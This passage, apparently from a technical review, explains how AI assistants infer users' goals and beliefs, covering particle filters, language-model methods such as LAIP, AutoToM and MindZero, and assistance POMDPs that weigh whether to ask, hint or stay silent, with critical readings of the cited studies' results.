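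The researchers also varied τ, which controls how consistently the simulated users choose. The filter reached a low error with τ at 1, 3 and 5, and when τ fell gradually from 5 to 1. With τ at 10, it learned more slowly and ended with a larger error. The appendix attributes this to users acting more randomly, which makes their choices less informative, but that explanation fits only one of the paper's two conflicting descriptions of τ. If the code uses the other, the poorer result at 10 needs a different explanation, perhaps that likelihoods close to zero let a few unlucky memory samples eliminate the right decay rate. Until someone establishes which meaning the code uses, the test can't be taken as evidence that erratic users are harder to learn about.

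The T-maze may not need sampling. If the user needs to remember only one sighting to know which object to look for, the assistant only has to track how many sightings the user still remembers, and it can do that exactly. Sampling is more useful where memories combine in complicated ways.

Another approach is to train a network that maps what the user saw and did directly to an approximate posterior over their beliefs, as in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026). This avoids sampling at each step, but the approximation gives every belief a separate probability, so it cannot represent that two uncertain beliefs are likely to be true or false together.

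### Plans that lead nowhere

People also make mistakes because they act before they have thought a plan through. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier particle filter designed to account for such mistakes. One of its puzzles is a maze with locked doors, keys that work only once, and three coloured gems. In one sequence, the player wants the blue gem and uses a key on the door that brings it closer, without noticing that it needed to collect two other keys, and can no longer reach the gem. An observer who assumes that people's plans succeed would have to conclude that the player never wanted the blue gem.

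Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method, *sequential inverse plan search*, models the player as someone who searches for a plan up to a limit, carries out whatever partial plan the search has found, and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The limit is the number of possible situations the player can examine in one search. It is drawn at random each time, and very long and very short searches are unlikely. The search is also slightly random, so it sometimes explores a poor option.

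Each particle consists of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. As the player moves, the filter extends a plan only when the player has moved past its end or departed from it, and it lowers the weight of particles that predicted different moves. This saves a lot of computation because the observer never has to solve the whole maze for every goal in advance.

When a few particles hold most of the weight, a particle filter *resamples* by copying the heavy ones and dropping the light ones. A goal that looked very unlikely early on may then have no particles left, and no later evidence can bring it back. To address this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues added a step they call rejuvenation. The filter sometimes proposes either a different goal for a particle, favouring goals near the player's current position, or a new plan starting around where the old one went wrong. It accepts or rejects each proposal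 by a rule that keeps the samples representative of the posterior.

They compared the method with a baseline that assumes softmax choice and has to compute what to do in every situation for every goal. Because this computation often failed to finish, they also ran a version that was told in advance which situations would come up, which no real assistant could know. The figures are the share of sequences in which the true goal ranked first, three quarters of the way through:

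| Puzzle | Possible goals | Sequential inverse plan search | Softmax baseline | Baseline with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Detecting an intruder on a network | 20 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

In the gem and intruder puzzles, the ordinary baseline did no better than guessing. For the gems, it also took 3,326 seconds to prepare, while the new method took 3.3 seconds. But the baseline with advance knowledge ranked the right goal first more often than the new method did in all four puzzles. At this stage, the new method mainly saved computing time, which is important for an assistant that has to keep up with its user.

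The better evidence that modelling partial plans helps is a pilot in which eight people judged the player's likely goal in ten sequences of play, six of them clumsy or failed. The new method's probabilities correlated with theirs at 0.89, and those of the baseline with advance knowledge at 0.51. When the player turned back to fetch a forgotten key, the baseline kept giving the wrong gem a higher probability, because softmax choice makes undoing a step fairly likely. In another small test, five people supplied the moves, and the method ranked their true goal first in 79 per cent of cases for the gems and 73 per cent for the blocks.

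Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assumed that the player can see the whole maze, so their model can represent a user who is hasty in looking for a contract but not one who is misinformed. The model also needs a fixed list of goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) relaxes that requirement by using what the observer sees to generate new goals. In a game of spelling with blocks, for instance, the filter adds "pink" to its candidate goals when the player places an "i" on top of an "n".

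### Users who change

Rejuvenation can restore a goal that the filter dropped too soon, but it still assumes that the person has had the same goal throughout. A type is fixed by definition, while a user's goals and memory can change over an afternoon at a computer. They may find the contract and turn to their mail, or get tired and start forgetting things.

The simplest remedy is to let the type change with a small probability before each action. With K types and a switching probability ε, the assistant replaces each probability P(θ) with

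(1 − ε) P(θ) + ε / K

and then applies Bayes' rule as usual. This is the same cycle of predicting and correcting by which the user updates their own belief.

Allowing for a change of type makes a large difference when the assistant has become too sure of the user's type. Suppose it has watched a contract seeker for so long that it assigns a probability of only one in a million to the mail reader. The user now starts reading mail, and each action is five times as likely for a mail reader as for either seeker. If types never change, the assistant needs nine such actions before the mail reader becomes more likely than not. With three types and a switching probability of 5 per cent, it needs three. The drawback is that old evidence counts for less over time, so the assistant can never become quite certain of a user's type, even when the user has not changed.

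A steady switching rate makes little sense when the assistant can see the moments at which changes happen. *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference* (Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2025) simulates a person and an assistant who share nine subtasks in a maze. While the person is on the way to a subtask, the assistant updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule. When the person finishes one, the assistant discards those probabilities and simulates where a sensible person would go next from that spot. It then mixes this prediction with equal probabilities for all the remaining subtasks, in case the person chooses less sensibly.

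This tracked the simulated person's intentions well but improved the outcome only slightly. The best version of the assistant earned an average reward of 775.2 when it inferred the intention, 776.1 when it was told, and 773.4 when it had no information. Lin and colleagues take the small gap between being told and inferring as a sign that inference works, but it is equally a sign that intentions hardly mattered in this maze, at least to an assistant that planned well under uncertainty. A simpler assistant, which treated its best guess as the truth, gained more from inference, with its average reward rising from 754.5 to 763.1.

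Some things about a user drift slowly while others change from moment to moment. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) studies drivers who repeatedly meet the same automated car as it tries to merge into their lane. Its filter is nested like the one for forgetful users, but the outer particles change over time. Each outer particle is a guess at how defensive the driver thinks the car is, and it shifts slightly at every step, with a 2 per cent chance of jumping to a random value. The inner particles track how the driver currently trades progress against safety, which changes much faster.

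In simulation, the filter's typical error in estimating the driver's impression was around 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reported errors were similar or smaller for 30 people in a driving simulator, but Mun and colleagues could not directly observe what a person really thinks of a car. They instead estimated it afterwards from each complete recording, using the same model of how drivers choose and the same indirect measure of their impressions as the filter. The low error therefore mainly shows that the filter's estimates match those its own model produces in hindsight. Predicting where the drivers would go is a fairer test, and the filter's predictions over the next five steps were only slightly less accurate for people than for simulated drivers.

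The designer still has to choose how fast a user's type can change in the model. If the rate is too low, the assistant keeps an outdated view of the user, and if it is too high, the assistant treats every slip as a change of mind. Learning the rate from the user's actions is risky when there are few of them, because the rate affects how the assistant interprets every action. *A Bayesian Dynamical System Model of Joint Action and Interpersonal Coordination* (2025) compares this to working out the best strategy for a game while changing its rules. The researchers instead ran the whole inference several times with different fixed rates. That works well for analysing a recording, but a live assistant would have to use a rate chosen from earlier users' data or run several filters side by side.

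The list of possible goals may also grow as the user acts. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick while a language model keeps proposing new goals to suit the scene. Once the oven is open, for example, putting food in it becomes a candidate. The filter raises a goal's probability when the person steers in the direction the robot would have taken to help with it.

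The system departs from plain Bayesian updating in two ways. First, it caps the probability of any goal at 0.95. If one other goal holds the remaining 0.05, it becomes the more probable goal after two actions that are each five times as likely under it as under the leading goal. Second, if the person is steering against what every candidate goal would require, the robot doesn't help with any of them. Bayes' rule alone doesn't include this option, even when every goal on the list fits badly.

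Twelve people tried the system on tabletop tasks, and 11 preferred it to plain joystick control and two other kinds of assistance. Participants spent less time steering than with the joystick alone, but finished about as quickly and succeeded about as often. Fu and colleagues compared only complete systems, so the study doesn't show how much the cap or the rule about poor fits contributed.

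## Using language models to propose and score explanations of behaviour

Fu and colleagues gave their robot arm a language model because nobody can list in advance everything a person might want to do in a kitchen, and the same is true of an office. Someone who opens the Inbox may want the contract or new mail, but may also be looking for an invoice or checking whether a colleague has replied, and could have any number of mistaken beliefs along with each goal. Two steps therefore limit inverse planning in open settings. Someone has to write down the hypotheses, and a planner has to work out how likely the observed action is under each one.

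A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, can help propose and score explanations of behaviour. Its training text describes many reasons for opening an inbox, so it can propose plausible ones. It can also estimate how likely a person with a given goal and belief is to take an action, without having to solve a planning problem. Since 2025, researchers have tried several ways of dividing the work between language models and conventional inference.

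### Leaving the arithmetic to Bayes' rule

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes a system called LAIP, which asks a language model for hypotheses about a person's preferences. In a separate request for each hypothesis, LAIP then asks the model for the probability of every possible action. When the person acts, ordinary code, rather than the model, applies Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hypothesis.

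They tested LAIP on a task similar to the food-truck task. A simulated diner walks past an open Chinese restaurant, finds the Japanese one closed and goes back to eat Chinese food, which suggests that it likes Japanese food best and Chinese second. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, LAIP gave this ranking a probability of 48.4 per cent among 20 hypotheses. GPT-4o alone gave it 1.2 per cent when asked for the probabilities directly and 11.9 per cent when told to reason step by step. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the diner still turned back, LAIP correctly lowered the probability to 0.3 per cent.

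A second study compared seven language models with an exact Bayesian calculation on ten such routes. When code applied Bayes' rule, the results correlated with the exact ones for all seven models, at 0.94 for GPT-4o and at least 0.55 for the others. When the language models received the same kind of likelihoods and had to combine them themselves, the results correlated significantly for only three of the seven. The models were evidently better at judging a single action than at combining the evidence. Gelpí and colleagues collected no human judgements on this task, so the study doesn't show whether the models' results match what people would infer.

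In open settings, a person may also do something that LAIP has not listed. LAIP then compares a description of the action with the listed actions and uses the likelihoods of the most similar ones. In one story, a simulated office worker likes Thai and Indian food but eats something else in three scenes out of four because she is ill or has little choice. LAIP gave the two true preferences a combined probability of 37 per cent. The language model alone gave them 5 per cent and put 62 per cent on a taste for plain or comforting food. Someone with only one restaurant in reach will eat there whatever they like, so the meal is about equally likely under every hypothesis and should barely change their probabilities. This was a single story, but an office assistant could easily make the same mistake by inferring a preference from how a user opens a file when only one way is available.

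### Thought tracing, step by step

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, adapted the particle filter to hypotheses written in ordinary sentences. Their algorithm, thought tracing, works through a text about a person:

1. The language model separates the person's actions from other events and notes what the person perceived at each point.
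2. It writes four hypotheses about what the person is thinking, which start with equal weights.
3. At each later step, it revises every hypothesis to take account of what the person has since seen and done.
4. It rates how likely the latest action was under each hypothesis, choosing from six options that run from about 90 per cent to below 10 per cent. Code converts the ratings to weights that add up to one.
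5. If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the program resamples. If the hypotheses have become too similar, the language model rewords them.
6. The language model summarises the weighted hypotheses for each step and inserts the summaries into the original text, which can then be used to answer questions about the person.

The weights are not posterior probabilities, although the procedure resembles a particle filter. The language model is given the latest action when it revises a hypothesis, then scores the hypothesis against that same action. A full particle filter corrects for this, but Kim and colleagues omit the correction because it needs probabilities that most commercial language models do not provide. The new ratings also replace the old weights instead of multiplying them. Earlier evidence therefore affects the result only through resampling and the wording of the hypotheses,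 and rewording cannot bring back an idea that resampling has removed.

Kim and colleagues tried the method on MMToM-QA, a set of questions about a person searching for something in a simulated apartment. Each question has two answers to choose from, so guessing would score 50 per cent. GPT-4o answered 56.5 per cent of 200 questions correctly on its own, 60 per cent with the traced thoughts, and 69 per cent when it also reasoned step by step. This last version got 93 per cent of the questions about beliefs right but only 43 per cent of those about goals, which is worse than guessing.

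The researchers found the reason by reading the language models' errors. When the person kept coming across an object and left it alone, the models often concluded that the person wanted it. A planner would conclude the opposite, because someone who wanted the object would have picked it up.

Keeping track of what the person had perceived usually improved the algorithm's scores more than weighting the hypotheses did. Removing the notes on what the person perceived lowered scores by as much as 21 points, depending on the model and the test. Giving all hypotheses equal weight lowered them by at most 9 points.

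Using a larger language model is one way to get better likelihoods, which should help with goals. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, used models of different sizes to score actions in the same benchmark. Accuracy rose only from 65.2 per cent with 8 billion parameters to 69.4 per cent with 405 billion. Training on simulated household behaviour improved every model they trained, whatever its size. To avoid training the largest model, they trained a small one and compared it with its untrained version. If training had doubled the small model's probability for opening the fridge, they doubled the large model's probability too, and then rescaled. The best combination reached 81.3 per cent, against 93 per cent for people. However, the training used 1,000 simulated episodes labelled with the person's goals and beliefs,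 and real offices do not produce such labels.

### Letting the program decide what to model

LAIP's designers decided that preferences mattered. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, leave that choice to the program. It starts with the latest moment in a story and the fewest mental states that could answer the question. A language model proposes a few values for each hidden variable and estimates the probabilities that connect them, such as how likely a person is to hold a certain belief after a certain observation. Code combines these estimates and gives the model a score:

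U = −H − α × (number of mental variables)

H is the entropy of the answer, which is high when the answer is uncertain, and α sets the penalty for complexity. If the score is below a threshold, the program tries adding different variables, such as a goal or a belief, and keeps the one that improves the score most. If no variable improves the score enough, the program also includes the previous moment.

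In one example, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them into a bouquet. The first model contains the state of the roses, what she observed and what she believes. These variables don't settle whether she noticed the damage, so the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The program then adds her goal and her action, which lets it account for the fact that a florist who wants a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to start arranging roses she knows are damaged.

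This scoring rule rewards confidence, but a model can be confident because it leaves out the right explanation. In the contract example, a model that contained only goals might give a probability close to 1 to the explanation that a user who opened the Inbox wanted to read mail. The program would then stop, without adding the possibility that the user was wrong about where the contract is. The threshold in the florist example is also low. With a model as simple as the first one, the program could stop once one of two answers had a probability of about 64 per cent. The AutoToM paper acknowledges that the program sometimes fails to add a mental state that matters.

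Still, the automatic choice of model worked well on existing tests. AutoToM with GPT-4o averaged 80.9 per cent accuracy across five benchmarks, compared with 63.4 per cent for GPT-4o alone and 82.7 per cent when people specified the model by hand. When the program did not discard unlikely hypotheses early, it processed 53 per cent more text for about the same accuracy.

### Writing the explanation as a program

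A language model can also write a model of the person, which conventional software then uses for planning and Bayesian inference. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, LIRAS. Its language model reads the instructions for a task and a series of pictures, and turns them into a formal description of the world's rules, the person's possible goals and what the person can see.

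On the food-truck scenes of Baker and colleagues, LIRAS's conclusions correlated with people's ratings at 0.80 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires. The original hand-built model's correlations were 0.78 and 0.91 on a slightly smaller set of the same scenes. Those of OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length, were 0.52 and 0.45. Ying and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash, the small model that had written the descriptions, draw conclusions from them without the inference software. The correlations dropped to 0.03 and 0.19, so a correct description alone was of little use to it.

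The approach is most useful when the instructions change the rules. In one maze of keys and gems, people who watched a player's first steps thought the player was after gem B. When the instructions said that a key could open any number of doors of its colour, people thought gem A was about as likely, because one key would now open both doors on the way to it. LIRAS made the same adjustment. Across all the mazes with this rule, LIRAS's judgements correlated with people's at 0.75, compared with 0.52 for o3. Under the four other sets of rules, o3 did about as well as LIRAS.

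LIRAS rejects descriptions that fail to run and tries again, but a description that runs can still get the rules wrong. The system also works only on grids, which it reads one square at a time. It needs instructions that list the available actions, and an office program doesn't come with a list of everything its users can do.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains behaviour without goals or beliefs. It argues that much everyday behaviour follows simple scripts, such as waiting for a green light and then crossing. Its system, ROTE, uses a language model to write many short Python programs that could have produced the observed behaviour, then weighs them using Bayes' rule, favouring shorter ones. Each program predicts one action for each situation. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε, for some small ε, and divides the rest equally among the alternatives.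 If there are five possible actions and ε is 0.1, a program that gets one more action right than an equally short rival becomes 36 times as probable.

Jha and colleagues report that ROTE was up to 50 per cent more accurate than competing methods, including AutoToM. They also report that it predicted human players' moves in a simple grid world as accurately as people did. Some of the tests favoured ROTE because the simulated agents ran on ten hand-written scripts, which is the kind of agent the method assumes. Running a finished program takes little compute, so the system does not have to query a language model for every prediction.

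Scripts omit the user's beliefs, which limits how useful they are to an assistant. "Open the Inbox, then search" describes the misinformed contract seeker well, and an assistant could use it to have the search box ready. But the script can't represent the user's belief that the contract is in the Inbox, so it gives the assistant no reason to mention the Archive.

### MindZero: moving the inference into training

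All these methods use a language model many times for each inference or need a planner at hand. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, instead train a small language model to produce hypotheses and their probabilities in one pass. For each situation, the model writes a list of hypotheses m₁ to m_N with probabilities q₁ to q_N that add up to one. Its reward is

R = Σ qᵢ [log P(a | mᵢ) + log P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

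where a stands for all the person's actions so far. The first sum is large when the model gives high probability to hypotheses that explain the actions and were plausible to begin with. The second part is the entropy, which rewards the model for spreading its probability.

The contract example shows how the two parts work together. After the user opens the Inbox, the likelihood times the prior is 0.060 for the informed seeker, 0.176 for the misinformed seeker and 0.277 for the mail reader. A model that lists these three types could assign probabilities in several ways:

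| Probabilities given to the three types | Reward without entropy | Full reward |
|---|---|---|
| All on the mail reader | −1.28 | −1.28 |
| One third each | −1.95 | −0.85 |
| The posterior (0.12, 0.34, 0.54) | −1.62 | −0.67 |

Without the entropy term, the model would do best to bet everything on the most probable type. With it, no assignment scores higher than the posterior. The highest possible reward for a given list is the logarithm of the sum of its products, here log 0.513, so the model also gains by listing hypotheses that explain the behaviour well. (As written, the formula would also pay for listing the same hypothesis twice, so duplicates should count as one.)

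During training, the model writes 32 answers for the same situation, and the training method makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. The method never compares a hypothesis with what the person wanted, so it needs recordings of behaviour but no labels of mental states. Such labels are hard to get because researchers cannot ask people what they believe at every click.

MindZero needs something to score the actions. In the grid world, Zhang and colleagues used a planner and gave all goals equal priors. In the household tests, a much larger language model, Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, estimated both the likelihoods and the priors. The scorer therefore contains the assumptions about how people act. If it rated every action as though users knew where all their files were, MindZero would learn to explain the misinformed seeker's click as an interest in mail, and its reward would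 not correct the mistake.

A goal that includes every object in the apartment makes almost any action likely, so without a prior, the model could score well by always proposing it. The large language model gives a low prior to both such goals and odd ones, such as putting an apple in the dishwasher.

#### Accuracy and cost

Zhang and colleagues compared MindZero with thought tracing and AutoToM on all 600 MMToM-QA questions. The figures in brackets are their estimates of the computation per question, in trillions of operations. They give no estimate for GPT-5.2 because OpenAI does not publish its size.

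| Method | Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | Qwen3 (235 billion) | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 34.8% (4.0) | 54.5% (80.4) | 65.0% |
| Thought tracing | 43.5% (232.9) | 59.8% (2,097.9) | 68.0% |
| AutoToM | 51.0% (23.4) | 67.5% (389.9) | 76.5% |
| MindZero | 77.8% (4.4) | – | – |

With the small model, MindZero was more accurate than AutoToM and used about a fifth of the computation. It was also more accurate than AutoToM running on the large Qwen3, with roughly a ninetieth of the computation. Only AutoToM with Google's Gemini 3 Flash did better, at 80.2 per cent. These comparisons leave out the computation used for training. MindZero was trained on 4,866 questions made from the benchmark's own training episodes, while the other methods had no training on this benchmark. An assistant that meets a new kind of task every day would need retraining each time unless its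 earlier training carried over.

#### Helping in simulation

In the grid world, a simulated person wants to put two of eight coloured objects next to each other, and a helper has to work out which two. The measure is the *speed-up*, which is the time the person needs alone divided by the time with help, minus one. A job that takes ten minutes alone and eight with help has a speed-up of 25 per cent.

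With two sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model that can read images, MindZero achieved 23.0 and 24.5 per cent, compared with 1.4 and −0.1 per cent for the untrained versions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash achieved nothing because their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked anything up.

Part of this gap may come from the instructions. The researchers told MindZero that the person always fetches the nearer of the two objects first, which was true of the simulated person, but they did not tell the untrained models. The appendix describes this hint as stronger guidance than the other models had, but the paper includes no test of MindZero without it.

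The household test was harder. The simulated person sets a table, prepares food or fills a fridge or dishwasher, and the helper has to guess which objects are needed, how many, and where they should go. These are the speed-ups:

| Model that guesses the goal | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Random goal | −2.2% |
| Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, untrained | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% |
| Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters | 12.3% |
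| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.7% |
| MindZero, trained from the 4-billion Qwen3 | 19.1% |

After training, the small model was more helpful than the large Qwen3 model that had supplied its rewards. This is plausible because judging whether an action fits a proposed goal is easier than coming up with the goal. Training worked less well for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which did best on the questions but reached only 4.3 per cent here. It could not write goals in the required format, so the researchers first trained it on examples from a larger Llama model, and it apparently learned that model's poor guesses along with the format.

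The speed-up fell from 19.1 per cent to 5.2 when Zhang and colleagues removed the entropy term, to 10.3 when they allowed only one hypothesis, and to 17.0 when they removed the prior. Keeping alternatives open mattered more here than having a good prior, because a helper that commits to one goal too early fetches the wrong things.

The test had only 16 episodes. The paper states that the test apartments differed from those used in training, but its appendix lists one of the two test apartments in both sets. The researchers also left AutoToM and thought tracing out of both helping tests because these methods were too slow. MindZero has therefore been shown to outperform them only at answering questions, and we don't know how much they would help if given enough time.

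#### Twelve people in a simulated apartment

The researchers then replaced the simulated person with 12 students, who each completed four of the household tasks on a computer. Compared with people working alone, the speed-up was 2.6 per cent with the untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, 19.7 per cent with MindZero and 23.4 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. MindZero's speed-ups ranged from 8 to 38 per cent across the four tasks, while the untrained model slowed people down on two.

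This is better evidence than the simulations, because the students did not follow the planner behind the simulated person, but the study is small. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between MindZero and Gemini (p = 0.24). Their standard errors and p-value can be reproduced from the averages for the four tasks, using a one-sided test for the p-value. With four data points, the test could miss even a fairly large difference. The students also had a set task, so the study doesn't show how MindZero would cope with someone who changed their mind or wanted no help.

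### The user model inside a chat assistant

A chat assistant may represent its user even if nobody designed it to. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used *probes* to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of an open-source chat model. Probes are small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A dashboard displayed these readings next to the conversation and let people change them. Changing them also changed how the chatbot behaved, so the information was affecting its answers.

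These attributes are only a small part of a user's type. An assistant that knows someone's age and education still knows almost nothing about where they think the contract is. Training a probe for that belief would require conversations in which the researchers knew what the user believed, which raises the problem of labels again.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the representation behaves like a posterior. A probe's output of 0.8 is the classifier's confidence, which may not match the chat model's. To act as a posterior, the representation would have to shift with each message by an amount that depends on how much more likely the message is from one type of user than from another, and shift back when later messages pointed the other way. This is possible in principle because Bayes' rule only adds up evidence on a logarithmic scale, so a single direction in the activations could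 hold the running total. Researchers could test for this behaviour with simulated users, for whom they know exactly how strong each piece of evidence is.

Many language models seem not to update on evidence as Bayes' rule requires. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend flights to simulated users whose preferences they had to infer from earlier choices. The recommendations improved less with further evidence than Bayes' rule would predict. Most of the models in Gelpí and colleagues' study could not combine likelihoods even when given them. In the grid world, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash constantly changed their guesses, which also suggests that they were not steadily accumulating evidence. Yet Gemini 3 Flash helped people in the simulated apartment about as well as MindZero did, so a language model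 can be useful without updating its guesses properly. A model's activations may also contain a better estimate than its answers do.

Training can bring a language model's answers closer to a Bayesian posterior. Qiu and colleagues trained language models to imitate the guesses of a Bayesian program, and the models improved both at recommending flights and at tasks they had not been trained on. MindZero is trained without such a program, using a reward that is highest when the stated probabilities match the posterior implied by its scorer. Measures of accuracy and speed-up cannot show whether those probabilities also match how often the inferred goals turn out to be right.

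## Deciding whether, when and how to help

What the assistant should do depends on both the posterior and how much each kind of help is worth to each type of user. In the contract example, suppose that telling the user the contract's location has a reward of 3 if they are misinformed and −1 otherwise, since it interrupts them unnecessarily. Staying silent has a reward of 0. The assistant can also first ask "Are you looking for the contract?", which subtracts 0.5 from the total reward, and decide once it has the answer.

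Telling a misinformed user something is worth 3, and telling any other user is worth −1. If p is the probability that the user is misinformed, telling them at once is therefore worth 3p − (1 − p), which is positive only when p is above one quarter. If the assistant asks first, the answer identifies a mail reader but doesn't distinguish a misinformed seeker from an informed one. When the user says yes, the assistant does best to tell them, though it will sometimes tell an informed seeker what they already know. The value of asking is therefore three times the probability of a misinformed seeker, minus the probability of an informed one, minus 0.5 for asking the question.

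| Moment | Probability that the user is misinformed | Stay silent | Tell | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the user acts | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| After they open the Inbox | 0.34 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| After they also search | 0.56 | 0 | 1.24 | 0.99 |

The assistant does best to stay silent at first, ask a question after the user opens the Inbox, and give a direct hint after they search. When the user opens the Inbox, the mail reader is still the most probable type, at 0.54, so an assistant that acted only on its best guess would say nothing and score 0 instead of 0.41. MindZero's helper lost nearly half its usefulness for a similar reason when it could keep only one hypothesis.

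The *value of information* is how much the assistant's expected result improves if it gets the answer before deciding, not counting the penalty for asking. Here it is 0.10 at the start, 0.54 after the user opens the Inbox and 0.25 after the user searches, so it exceeds the penalty of 0.5 only after the first action. At that point telling is already better than silence, and the answer is useful only for sparing a mail reader the interruption, which avoids a loss of 1 with probability 0.54. The search makes the question less useful because it makes a mail reader less probable.

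A question has no value if every answer would lead to the same help, however uncertain the assistant is. For example, in the maze that Lin and colleagues simulated, an assistant that planned well gained almost nothing even from being told the person's intention. The choice of question also matters. "Where do you expect the contract to be?" would also separate the two seekers. If asking it carried the same penalty of 0.5 and users answered truthfully, it would be the best choice even before the user had done anything, with a value of 0.10.

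### The assistance POMDP

The table treats each moment as the assistant's only chance to help. In practice the assistant can also wait and watch, which may answer the question for free. To compare waiting with asking, it has to plan several steps ahead, and the assistance POMDP is the model for doing that. It has the same parts as the user's own POMDP:

- **States**: the state of the world, s, together with the user's type θ and, where it matters, their current belief or memory.
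- **Actions**, a: the kinds of help the assistant can give, including none.
- **Transitions**: how the world changes, which depends on what the user does next.
- **Observations**: the user's actions and, in most of these studies, the state of the world.
- **Rewards**: what the outcome is worth to the user, minus the cost of the help.

Write u for the user's action and π(u | s, θ, a) for the probability that a user of type θ takes it after receiving help a. This is the action likelihood from before, except that it now allows for the help. The transition probabilities are then

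P(s′ | s, θ, a) = Σᵤ π(u | s, θ, a) T(s′ | s, u, a)

where the sum runs over everything the user might do. The assistant's posterior plays the same part in this problem that the belief b plays in the user's. It sums up the history, and the assistant chooses its help on the basis of it.

In the contract example, the user will search with probability 0.43 after opening the Inbox. If they do, giving them the hint is worth 1.24, and if they don't, the assistant does best to stay silent. Waiting for one more action is therefore worth 0.43 × 1.24 = 0.53, which is more than the 0.41 for asking now. This assumes that the hint is still worth 3 after the wait, but a misinformed user will have spent that time searching in the wrong place. If the delay reduces the hint's value below about 2.5, the assistant should ask at once. The right moment to help depends on how quickly the help loses its value and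 on what the next action is likely to reveal.

### From an assistance game to a POMDP

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) describe an assistance game as one in which two players, the user and the assistant, act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a goal θ that only the user knows. They trace the idea to Fern and colleagues, who called such problems hidden-goal Markov decision processes, and to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), who called them cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that earns the highest expected total reward. Solutions are hard to find because each player's best policy depends on the other's.

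The game becomes an assistance POMDP once we treat the user's policy as fixed. The user's next action is then random, with probabilities that depend on the state, the goal and the help, as in the formula above. The assistant only has to reason about a partly hidden environment, rather than a second player's strategy. Its best policy in this POMDP is the best response to that user policy. Laidlaw and colleagues credit the result to Shah and colleagues (2020).

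A user with a fixed policy may still react to help, since π depends on the assistant's action. The rule by which they react stays the same whatever strategy the assistant follows. A user who realises the assistant is watching their clicks and starts clicking to inform it breaks this assumption.

### Why some planners never ask

Solving an assistance POMDP exactly takes too much computation in all but small cases, so assistants use approximations. A common one, QMDP, assumes that the assistant will know the user's type for certain after its next action. It works out the value Q_θ(a) of each action for each type under that assumption and takes the average:

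Q(a) = Σ P(θ | history) Q_θ(a)

where the sum runs over the types. This is cheap because the planner solves one ordinary decision problem per type and never has to work out how its posterior might change.

In the contract example, QMDP assumes that the assistant will find out who the user is whether it asks or stays silent. Asking carries an extra penalty of 0.5, so QMDP never asks. After the user opens the Inbox, the values are 1.03 for silence, 0.53 for asking and 0.37 for telling. After the search, silence still scores higher than giving the hint, by 1.68 to 1.24, because QMDP assumes that the assistant will know by the next step whether the user needs the hint. It makes the same assumption at the next step, so the assistant may never give the hint unless delay reduces the reward.

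The approximation does less harm when the assistant receives information without acting to gather it. The robot arm in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* uses this approximation to plan, but the person steers continuously, so each joystick movement gives more evidence about the goal.

The planner in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* can account for the value of information. It simulates many possible futures, each time drawing a user type at random from the posterior and predicting how that user would respond to the advice. Because the futures branch according to the user's response, the simulations reflect how much different advice would reveal. A suggestion also provides information about the user if some types would accept it and others would reject it, but not if every type would accept it.

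### When correct advice makes things worse

An assistant that knows the best way to do a task can still harm a user by recommending it. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows this with a task of at most two steps. Going left at the start earns 0.5 and ends the task. Going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1, so the best plan is to go right twice. An inexperienced user goes left at the start and earns 0.5, but would choose at random if they reached the second step.

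Suppose that this user accepts any suggestion with probability α and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. If the assistant suggests going right both times, the expected reward is

(1 − α)/2 + α²

The first term comes from users who ignore the first suggestion and safely go left, and the second from users who accept both suggestions. Users who accept only the first suggestion guess at the second step and earn nothing on average. At α = 0.25, the advice reduces the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.44, and it is better than no advice only if α is above 0.5.

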